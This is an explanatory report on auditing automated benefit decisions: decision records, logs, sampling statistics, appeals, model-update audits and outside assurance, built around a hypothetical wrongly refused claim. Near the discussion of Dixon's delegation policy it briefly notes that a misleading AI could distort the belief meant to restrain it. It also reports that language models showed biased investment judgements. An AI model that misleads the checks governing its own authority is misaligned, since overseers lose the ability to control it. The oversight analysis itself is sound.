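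Parliament has also made exceptions to review by a person. Under Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), tax software may grant a review request if the taxpayer makes a new claim or supplies new evidence. Finnish Customs also automates some reviews, though never penalties. Both arrangements give people faster corrections. But if the benefits office let software reverse refusals whenever claimants sent newer payslips, caseworkers might never notice that the same fault had caused all the refusals.

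The most disputed limit allows only rules that people write. Officials can easily trace each decision to the rule that produced it, but the limit excludes learning systems that might decide some cases more accurately. According to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026), the Confederation of Finnish Industries wants to amend the constitution so that AI can make decisions, and to place more of the responsibility on managers and organisations than on individual officials. That would suit a system whose behaviour no single official can predict, but it would also make it easier for each person involved to blame the organisation.

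Under the limit, learning systems can still advise on decisions. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, describes a Swedish example from research by the think tank Demos Helsinki. Since 2020, Sweden's employment service has used machine learning to help decide which jobseekers get more personal support. Officials formally make the decision but must give separate reasons if they depart from the recommendation. Johannes Mikkonen of Demos Helsinki warns that such officials may keep the responsibility while losing some of their influence. In Finland, the rules on deployment decisions would not cover similar advice as long as an official checked and approved each result, although EU law could still apply.

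Reform has been slow. Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025) records that the justice ministry began a study in December 2025 of how the law would need to change before authorities could use AI in official procedures. The study runs until the end of 2027. The ministry notes that an earlier project found little concrete demand from authorities for AI in decision-making.

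The Finnish government has moved faster on advice, proposing in 2026 to let authorities use AI to answer the public's questions, ideally from 1 January 2027. Its proposal, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Hallitus, 2026), would require authorities to check beforehand that the advice was lawful, monitor it, and let people talk to a human. One response to the draft on the consultation site Lausuntopalvelu.fi (2026) objected that the draft weakened the duty to monitor quality after launch and offered no concrete guarantees.

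Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that the small municipality of Humppila replaced some of two directors' work with AI. The deputy ombudsman is examining which tasks the municipality handed over to AI and who is responsible for them, but has not alleged misconduct.

### The cleaner's decision record

A deployment decision covers thousands of claims. An appeal body also needs a decision record, the stored facts from which an outsider can reconstruct how one decision was made and by whose authority. With invented dates, the cleaner's might look like this:

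| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form received 2 June; tax record for March to May, retrieved 3 June; payslip of 29 May in the file but not used by the model |
| Versions | Model 4.2; data program 1.9; threshold table of 1 February |
| Rule | Draft a refusal at a score of 70 or more |
| Score | 74 |
| Authority relied on | Director's approval of the threshold, 1 February; caseworker's written authority to refuse claims |
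| What the reviewer saw | Claim number and score in a list of 50; file not opened |
| Outcome | Refused, 9 June, 16:42 |
| Reasons | Average earnings from March to May too high |
| Notice | Letter posted 10 June, stating that software drafted the refusal and how to appeal |
| Appeal | Open until 10 July; result and cause of any error to follow |

The record is short because it refers to documents that the office stores once. The minutes explaining the choice of three months apply to every claim, so the record needs only the version number used to find them.

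A record is sufficient if someone who took no part in the decision can use it to answer the questions an appeal is likely to raise. The office could test this by giving ten records to a caseworker from another team, who would try to reproduce each score, name the months used, find out who approved the threshold and say what the person who signed had read. If the caseworker has to telephone someone for an answer, the record has a gap. A record can be sufficient for one purpose and not another. The cleaner's record would let an appeal body correct her refusal, but somebody would have to compare many records to find out whether the office treats people with changing hours worse than others.

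A sufficient record may be unfavourable to the office. The most useful entry in the cleaner's record is "file not opened", which is also the entry the office would least like to show a court.

### What ordinary logs miss

A log usually lists what software and people did, so it omits material that never reached them. Finland's Information Management Act requires authorities to register each step in a matter and the documents they handled in it. Such a register would show that a caseworker read a cleaner's tax record, but not that she also had a payslip the caseworker never received.

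Suppose an office that handles claims adds software that summarises each file and picks out the five most relevant documents. The caseworker reads all five, and the log shows a careful review. A payslip may be missing from the five because the claimant never sent it, because the scan was unreadable, or because the software ranked it sixth. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the office should list every document it held, mark which ones the caseworker could see, and record why the rest were left out. Whoever writes the ranking rule has some of the real authority over the claim, and without that list nobody could see that authority being used.

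Logs can also leave it unclear when a draft became official. The software might set the cleaner's status to "refused" on the night of 3 June, six days before anyone signed. If the housing department's system reads that status and stops her rent support on 4 June, she is affected by the refusal before anyone has made it. Finnish authorities must register the time of the decision that closes a matter. The benefits office could go further and record who or what changed the status, on what authority, and which other systems acted on it. This record would show what had happened and when, though it could not settle the legal question that divided the judges in the Pintarich case, which was whether an official letter was a decision.

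Decisions made by agents need fuller records, because an agent chooses its own steps and may choose differently next time. Rerunning the settlement agent on the cook's claim might not reproduce her €240 payment, so the office has to record what happened at the time. The record has to include the mandate in force, the payslips the agent opened, the table it received from the document agent, its calculation, and the limits and remaining budget at the time of payment. If the table listed her net pay instead of her gross pay, the record would show that the document agent made the mistake.

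Recent proposals for agents add to this list. Under Kurz and colleagues' rule that new evidence cancels an approval, the office would have to record which documents existed when a caseworker approved a payment. It could also keep the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues want from agents. A signature proves who sent a report but doesn't prove that the report is true, so the payment system should also keep its own log.

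### What records cost

Detailed records create risks for the people in them. The cleaner's file would hold her earnings, rent and claim history for years. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such records could do harm if they leaked, and might interest law enforcement or surveillance programmes. They recommend strict access controls and a log of who viewed which records. Records can also create risks for caseworkers. A log showing that a file was open for two seconds is good evidence for the cleaner, but a manager could use the same log to press staff to work faster.

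Writing records also takes time away from examining claims. If caseworkers spent three minutes writing notes on each of the 1,500 refusals they examine, that would take 75 hours a month, enough to examine about 110 more claims. The office should let software record which documents someone opened, and ask caseworkers to write only what software cannot record, such as why they believed a payslip.

Preparing and checking a procedure also takes work. Finér reports that Finland's immigration service, which has automated decisions on eight types of residence permit, now spends more time on complicated cases, quality assurance and testing. At Norway's welfare agency, one employee could handle more than a hundred sick-pay cases a day before the agency automated the easy ones, and fewer than ten afterwards. The remaining cases are harder, so the drop does not mean that employees became less productive,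 but an office that budgets for a simple cut in staff is likely to need more people than it planned for.

Some records exist mainly to satisfy a rule. For example, a director can approve a statement of purpose that somebody wrote after buying the software. Similarly, "the procedure was tested" would read the same whether the test went well or badly. A specific result, such as "We tested 500 old claims and 14 came out wrong", is harder to write without running the test, and an outsider can check it.

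The party under review usually holds the records, and this problem is harder to fix. The office could lose the cleaner's record, rewrite it, or release only the parts that help its case. As a partial remedy, the office could send the appeal body a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the decision. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the record later, so the appeal body could check for changes without storing anyone's payslips.

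The cleaner might be able to tell that a record was false or incomplete from the start, which a fingerprint cannot reveal. If the refusal letter listed the months the office had used and the documents it held, she could see that it had counted the wrong months and that her latest payslip had been in the file all along.

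## Inspecting decisions in use and changing who decides

The cleaner can check the record of her own claim, but she cannot tell how many other people the office has wrongly refused. To find that out, an inspector must compare the office's rules with what its staff and software do, and estimate from a sample of claims how often the result is wrong. The director can then use the findings to give the software more or less authority.

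### Comparing the rules with daily practice

An inspector would list every point at which somebody decides something, from the purpose of the system to its shutdown. For each one, the inspector asks who has the right to decide, who has the computer access to do so, and who did it last time. In the benefits office, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Who may make it | What the inspector finds |
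|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The director | Two technicians can also change it, and the system alerts nobody when they do |
| Choose the earnings data | The handbook does not say | The data team chose three months without asking the director |
| Refuse a claim | A caseworker who has examined it | Caseworkers sign 500 of the 2,000 draft refusals without opening the files |
| Stop the model | The director | Nobody has ever tried, and only the supplier knows how |

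People asked how they work tend to describe the procedure in the handbook, so the inspector should check interviews against the logs and spend a morning watching caseworkers. It also helps to have staff demonstrate a power, for example by switching off a test copy of the model. If that takes them three days and several calls to the supplier, the director's right to stop the model would be of little use in an emergency.

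### Deciding a random sample again

The inspector should draw claims at random from the full register, because a manager who supplies a list might leave out awkward files. The inspector should also sample each route through the office separately, because a single random sample of 300 from all 10,000 claims would include only about 15 of the refusals that caseworkers sign without opening the file. The inspector could instead draw 300 of the 8,000 awards, 100 of the 500 unopened refusals and 100 of the 1,500 claims that caseworkers examined.

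People who took no part in the original decisions then decide each claim again. They should not see the score, the draft letter or the outcome, since any of these could sway them. They also need evidence that the software did not use, because with only the three-month earnings record they would refuse the cleaner's claim too.

These reviewers also make mistakes, which matters most when few awards are wrong. Suppose 2% of awards are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5% of claims. In a sample of 300, they would flag nearly all of the six wrong awards, but also about 15 of the 294 correct ones, so the office would appear to have an error rate of 7%. A second reviewer should therefore recheck the flagged files, mixed with some unflagged ones, without being told which are which. That would remove most of the false alarms.

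If the second check confirms six errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 60 to 340 wrong awards a month.

Some awards may be wrong even if a sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random awards are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to 80 awards a month could still be wrong. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without an error. Examining that many at 40 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, which is all the time the ten caseworkers have for examining claims in two months.

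The limit is much looser for small groups. If 8% of claimants have recently lost working hours, a sample of 300 includes about 24 of them. Even if the inspector finds no errors among those 24, the group's error rate could still be nearly 12%. The inspector should draw extra claims from any group the office has reason to worry about.

Errors are more common among the unopened refusals, so they are easier to measure. If 30 of the 100 refusals in the sample are wrong, then probably between 110 and 190 of all 500 are wrong. That estimate is precise enough to act on, but it doesn't help people outside the sample who were wrongly refused. The office should therefore examine the other 400 files too, which would take about 270 hours.

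### Learning from appeals

At an error rate of 2%, about 160 of the 8,000 awards are wrong. If one in ten of the people affected appeals, appeals reveal about 16 of these errors, and an office that relied on appeals alone would estimate its error rate at 0.2%. The number revealed may be even lower, because people who are overpaid have little reason to appeal. A later fall from 16 to eight could mean either that the office had halved its mistakes or that it had made the appeal form harder to find.

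The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of how often decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 12 of 20 appeals succeed, that does not mean 60% of all decisions are wrong. Balachandran (2026) explains in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that such estimates are valid only if people choose which cases to check without knowing how they turned out. Adding cases because somebody complained therefore biases the result. The inspector should keep appeals apart from the random sample.

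Appeals are better at revealing kinds of mistake that nobody thought to look for. Once the cleaner's appeal had drawn attention to the earnings record, the office could search its files for everyone whose latest payslip was well below their three-month average. The agency behind Robodebt did nothing like this when tribunals rejected its debts. Phoning some of the people who dropped their appeals would also be worthwhile, because they may have given up over the delay rather than because the refusal was right.

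### Outcomes that nobody sees

The benefits office can check whether it was right to refuse a claim by looking at the claimant's payslips. A lender cannot check a refusal this way, because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. Suppose software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those 700 fail to repay. The lender knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong, but it cannot tell from its records whether 30 or 240 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid.

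A lender's records show whether people repaid only if it approved them. This selective labels problem, which also affects studies of bail, can last indefinitely if the lender retrains its model on those records, because the new model learns only about the kinds of people the old one approved. The lender could avoid this by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money when they default, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random. The alternative is to compare strict and lenient decision makers, as researchers did with bail judges, but this works only if cases reach them more or less at random.

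Other outcomes arrive too late to be of much use. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) proposes that organisations meanwhile watch for changes in the incoming data, in how long decisions take, and in how often people override the software. If the share of claimants with irregular earnings suddenly doubled, for example, the office would have a reason to inspect early. But these signals detect change, and the fault in the cleaner's case had been there since the data team chose the tax record. Solozobov also accepts that such records cannot show whether a person's override was a real judgement or a formality.

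### Tracing a mistake to its cause

For each wrong decision, the inspector works backwards from the letter and changes one thing at a time. In the cleaner's case, the inspector could rerun the model with last month's earnings. If the cleaner's score dropped from 74 to 52, the old earnings data would explain the draft refusal. The inspector could then give her complete file to a caseworker. If the caseworker made an award, the office would know that opening the file could have prevented the mistake.

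Solozobov gives a similar example from fraud detection. A payment scores 0.72 and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If it turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator has to ask whether the score was wrong or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, and needs a record of how the threshold was chosen. In Solozobov's ratings, software with fixed rules can supply nearly all the information such an investigation needs, while systems of several agents cannot fully supply any of it. These ratings come from analysing the designs, not from real investigations, but they suggest the office would find its settlement agent harder to investigate than its payment rules.

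Suppose that 18 of the 30 wrong refusals come from out-of-date earnings data, seven from documents the software could not read, and five from a legal error in the office's handbook. Caseworkers with more time might have caught the first 25, but they would probably have missed the last five because they use the same handbook.

### Widening and narrowing the software's authority

Most of these faults can be repaired without changing who decides. The director could correct the handbook and have the model use more recent earnings. Having caseworkers decide every claim from someone whose hours have changed would move authority from software to people. The director might also give the software authority over some claims that caseworkers now decide, such as those from people with steady earnings, if it made fewer mistakes than caseworkers on those claims in the sample.

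The director should decide beforehand which results will lead to a change, since a bad result is easy to explain away afterward. Suppose the software may keep making awards without review only if the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong. In a sample of 300, the software passes with three errors and fails with four. Software with a true error rate of 2% would fail this test about 85% of the time, although it meets the standard. With a sample of 3,000, it would pass about 97% of the time. If the office can inspect only small samples, it has to accept a looser standard or take authority away from software that meets the current one.

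Dixon proposes adjusting authority gradually. The June 2026 policy resets α, the AI's share in the final decision, in every round. The choice depends on a "state" with seven parts: the organisation's belief about current conditions, the AI's recommendation, the recommendation of an independently validated process, a risk measure called Belief-at-Risk, the AI's stated confidence, its record of reliability, and any other checks. The office's inspection results would go into the record of reliability.

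The belief changes by Bayes' rule. Suppose the office distinguishes months when earnings are steady from months when many employers are cutting hours. Last month it put the chance of unsettled earnings at 10%. In the past, 5% of steady months led to an unsettled one, and 80% of unsettled months led to another. Before it sees any new evidence, the office therefore puts the chance at 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. The AI then analyses this month's claims and gives a weight of 0.7 to unsettled earnings and 0.3 to steady ones. The new belief is

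(0.7 × 0.125) ÷ (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 25%

Belief-at-Risk is H × (1 + D) × C, where H measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 to 1, D measures how sharply it has just moved, and C is the expected loss. If the office puts the loss at €100 in steady months and €500 in unsettled ones, and the belief was not moving last month, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 66 last month to 177 now.

The policy then picks the α with the highest expected value, after subtracting penalties for operational risk, for delegating while Belief-at-Risk is high, for departing from the validated process, and for the cost of stepping in. It also counts the effect on later rounds. In a simplified version that leaves out the later rounds and two of the penalties, the office might maximise

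100α − 0.4α × (Belief-at-Risk) − 50α²

If α can change only in steps of 0.25, its best value was 0.75 last month and is 0.25 now. If the office used α to blend the software's figure with its own, an award would change even if both figures stayed the same, which would be hard to defend for a benefit whose amount the law fixes. The office would do better to use α to decide how many kinds of claim the software may handle.

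Dixon tested the policy in simulated investment markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The average annual growth was:

| Quality of the AI | Validated process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy gave good protection against a fragile AI, but its caution cost 2.8 percentage points a year when the AI was perfect. It ranked first overall against five simpler rules, but half of the ranking came from a score that rewards the kind of caution built into the policy. The other half measured returns relative to risk, and there the policy only tied with a rule that relies on the AI's stated confidence. The belief also depends on evidence from the AI itself, so a misleading AI could distort the belief meant to restrain it.

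### When the software changes

An inspection covers the software as it was on the day, and a supplier may replace it the following week. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026) measured how quickly an audit goes out of date. Facchini gave language models from five companies a startup pitch and had them decide whether to invest and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests.

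After a year, suppliers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name but showed a different pattern of preferences. For example, its bonus for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The change in the whole pattern was statistically significant, but no change in a single preference passed the strictest test. Facchini cannot say what caused the change, and the 2025 responses have no record of which model gave them.

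Every model favoured founders from elite universities each time it judged the main pitch, so the bias persisted when newer models replaced older ones, but it took a different form. DeepSeek's older model gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders, while its successor gave them €9,403 more. Over the same change, elite founders' lead in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the check on amounts would have reported an improvement.

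New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but the suppliers in Facchini's study promise at most six months' notice before they retire a model. In both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised. Facchini recommends that organisations ask for a fixed version, record which version answered each request, and test again whenever the supplier announces a change. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model has more control, but it can still make an audit out of date by changing the threshold or the data.

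Repeating a full inspection after every update would take a lot of work. Balachandran's method, from September 2026, avoids most of this by checking only the cases where the old and new versions disagree. When the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cannot make one version's error rate higher than the other's.

Suppose the office runs versions 4.2 and 4.3 on the same 10,000 claims and they disagree on 200. The answer to each claim is yes or no, so exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. If the new version is right about 120 and the old one about 80, the new version makes 40 fewer mistakes, which lowers the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. The office has to check only the 200 claims to learn this. If the versions disagreed on only 30 claims, the new one could make at most 30 more mistakes than the old one, which would raise the error rate by 0.3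 points. An office willing to accept a rise of one point would not need to check any of those claims.

The full method also allows for chance, and the office can stop checking as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Balachandran tested it mainly on 715 pairs of models that classify text, documents and images. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no human checking. When the versions disagreed too often to skip checking, a typical test needed 327 checked cases, compared with 2,906 for checking at random. The method caught 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by two points or more, and gave no false alarms about harmless ones.

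The comparison shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both versions refuse the cleaner's claim, the comparison does not flag it. Five updates that each raise the error rate by 0.9 points would also all pass, although together they raise it by 4.5 points. The office should therefore sometimes compare the latest version with one from several years ago. This requires either the old software, which a supplier may already have retired, or its saved answers to the same claims. The method also does not cover free-form text, such as the letters an agent writes, whose quality people have to judge.

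### Taking decisions back

The director has the right to switch the model off. But the ten caseworkers can examine only 1,500 claims a month, so 8,500 people would be waiting after one month and 17,000 after two. The director would therefore probably leave a faulty model running.

Caseworkers can lose the skill of calculating awards by hand while they are still employed to check them. A caseworker who has spent three years correcting the software's drafts may be slow to calculate an award from payslips, and one who joined after the office automated its awards may never have learned how. The office could test whether its caseworkers still have the skill by having a few of them work without the software for a week.

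The inspection can help staff keep their skills. If caseworkers decided the 500 sampled claims again, each taking only claims they had not handled before, they would practise making whole decisions without a draft. This would take 333 hours. Doing it every month would use a third of their time and leave 500 more refusals unexamined, while doing it every three months would use about a ninth of their time.

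The office can also return some decisions to caseworkers. If 8% of claimants have recently lost hours, caseworkers could decide those 800 claims in about 530 hours a month and still examine 700 others. To stop the model completely, the office would need an emergency plan, such as provisional payments that it corrects later.

### Who should inspect

The office's own quality team has the best access and costs the least. At €100 per review, inspecting 500 claims would cost €50,000. If the inspection led the office to prevent 150 wrongful refusals a month, each costing €1,000, it would save three times that amount in the first month. But the team works for the director, who bought the model and may not want to hear that buying it was a mistake. The team would be more independent if it reported to the ministry.

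A regulator is independent of the director and can often demand documents, but it has many organisations to watch, while an outside auditor can spend weeks on one office. But if the office chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose the next contract. The ministry could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor for a fixed term and publishing the report.

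Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a detailed method for outside inspectors. The inspector interviews everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The inspector then rates each stage of the work on a four-level scale, with separate ratings for how people did the work and for its results. The lowest overall grade means the inspector did not get enough access, so an organisation cannot earn a good report by withholding evidence.

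Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large company about an abandoned tool for labelling business documents. The company had built the tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and one of the designers described "building something that no one was asking for". They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

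These trials tested only half of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance figures or documents from either organisation, and they interviewed nobody who needed housing. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. The experts generally thought the method would be usable, but one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, and others worried about the cost. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to pay for the research. The case for having outsiders inspect AI systems is still reasonable, but the trials do not show that this improves decisions.

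People affected by decisions often notice harm first, but each knows only their own case. With public registers, they can at least find out which systems exist. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About a quarter did not specify what data the system used. Entries rarely covered how staff learned to use a system or recognise its failures, they included little about how officials exercised their own judgement, and many contained nothing about the possibility that the software could be wrong.

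Das and colleagues studied only the register, so some of these departments may train their staff well without saying so. But an outsider could not tell them apart from departments that offer no training. A similar entry for the benefits office might say that employees use machine learning to process claims faster and more consistently. The cleaner would learn from it that the model exists, but not that the office refuses 500 people a month without opening their files.
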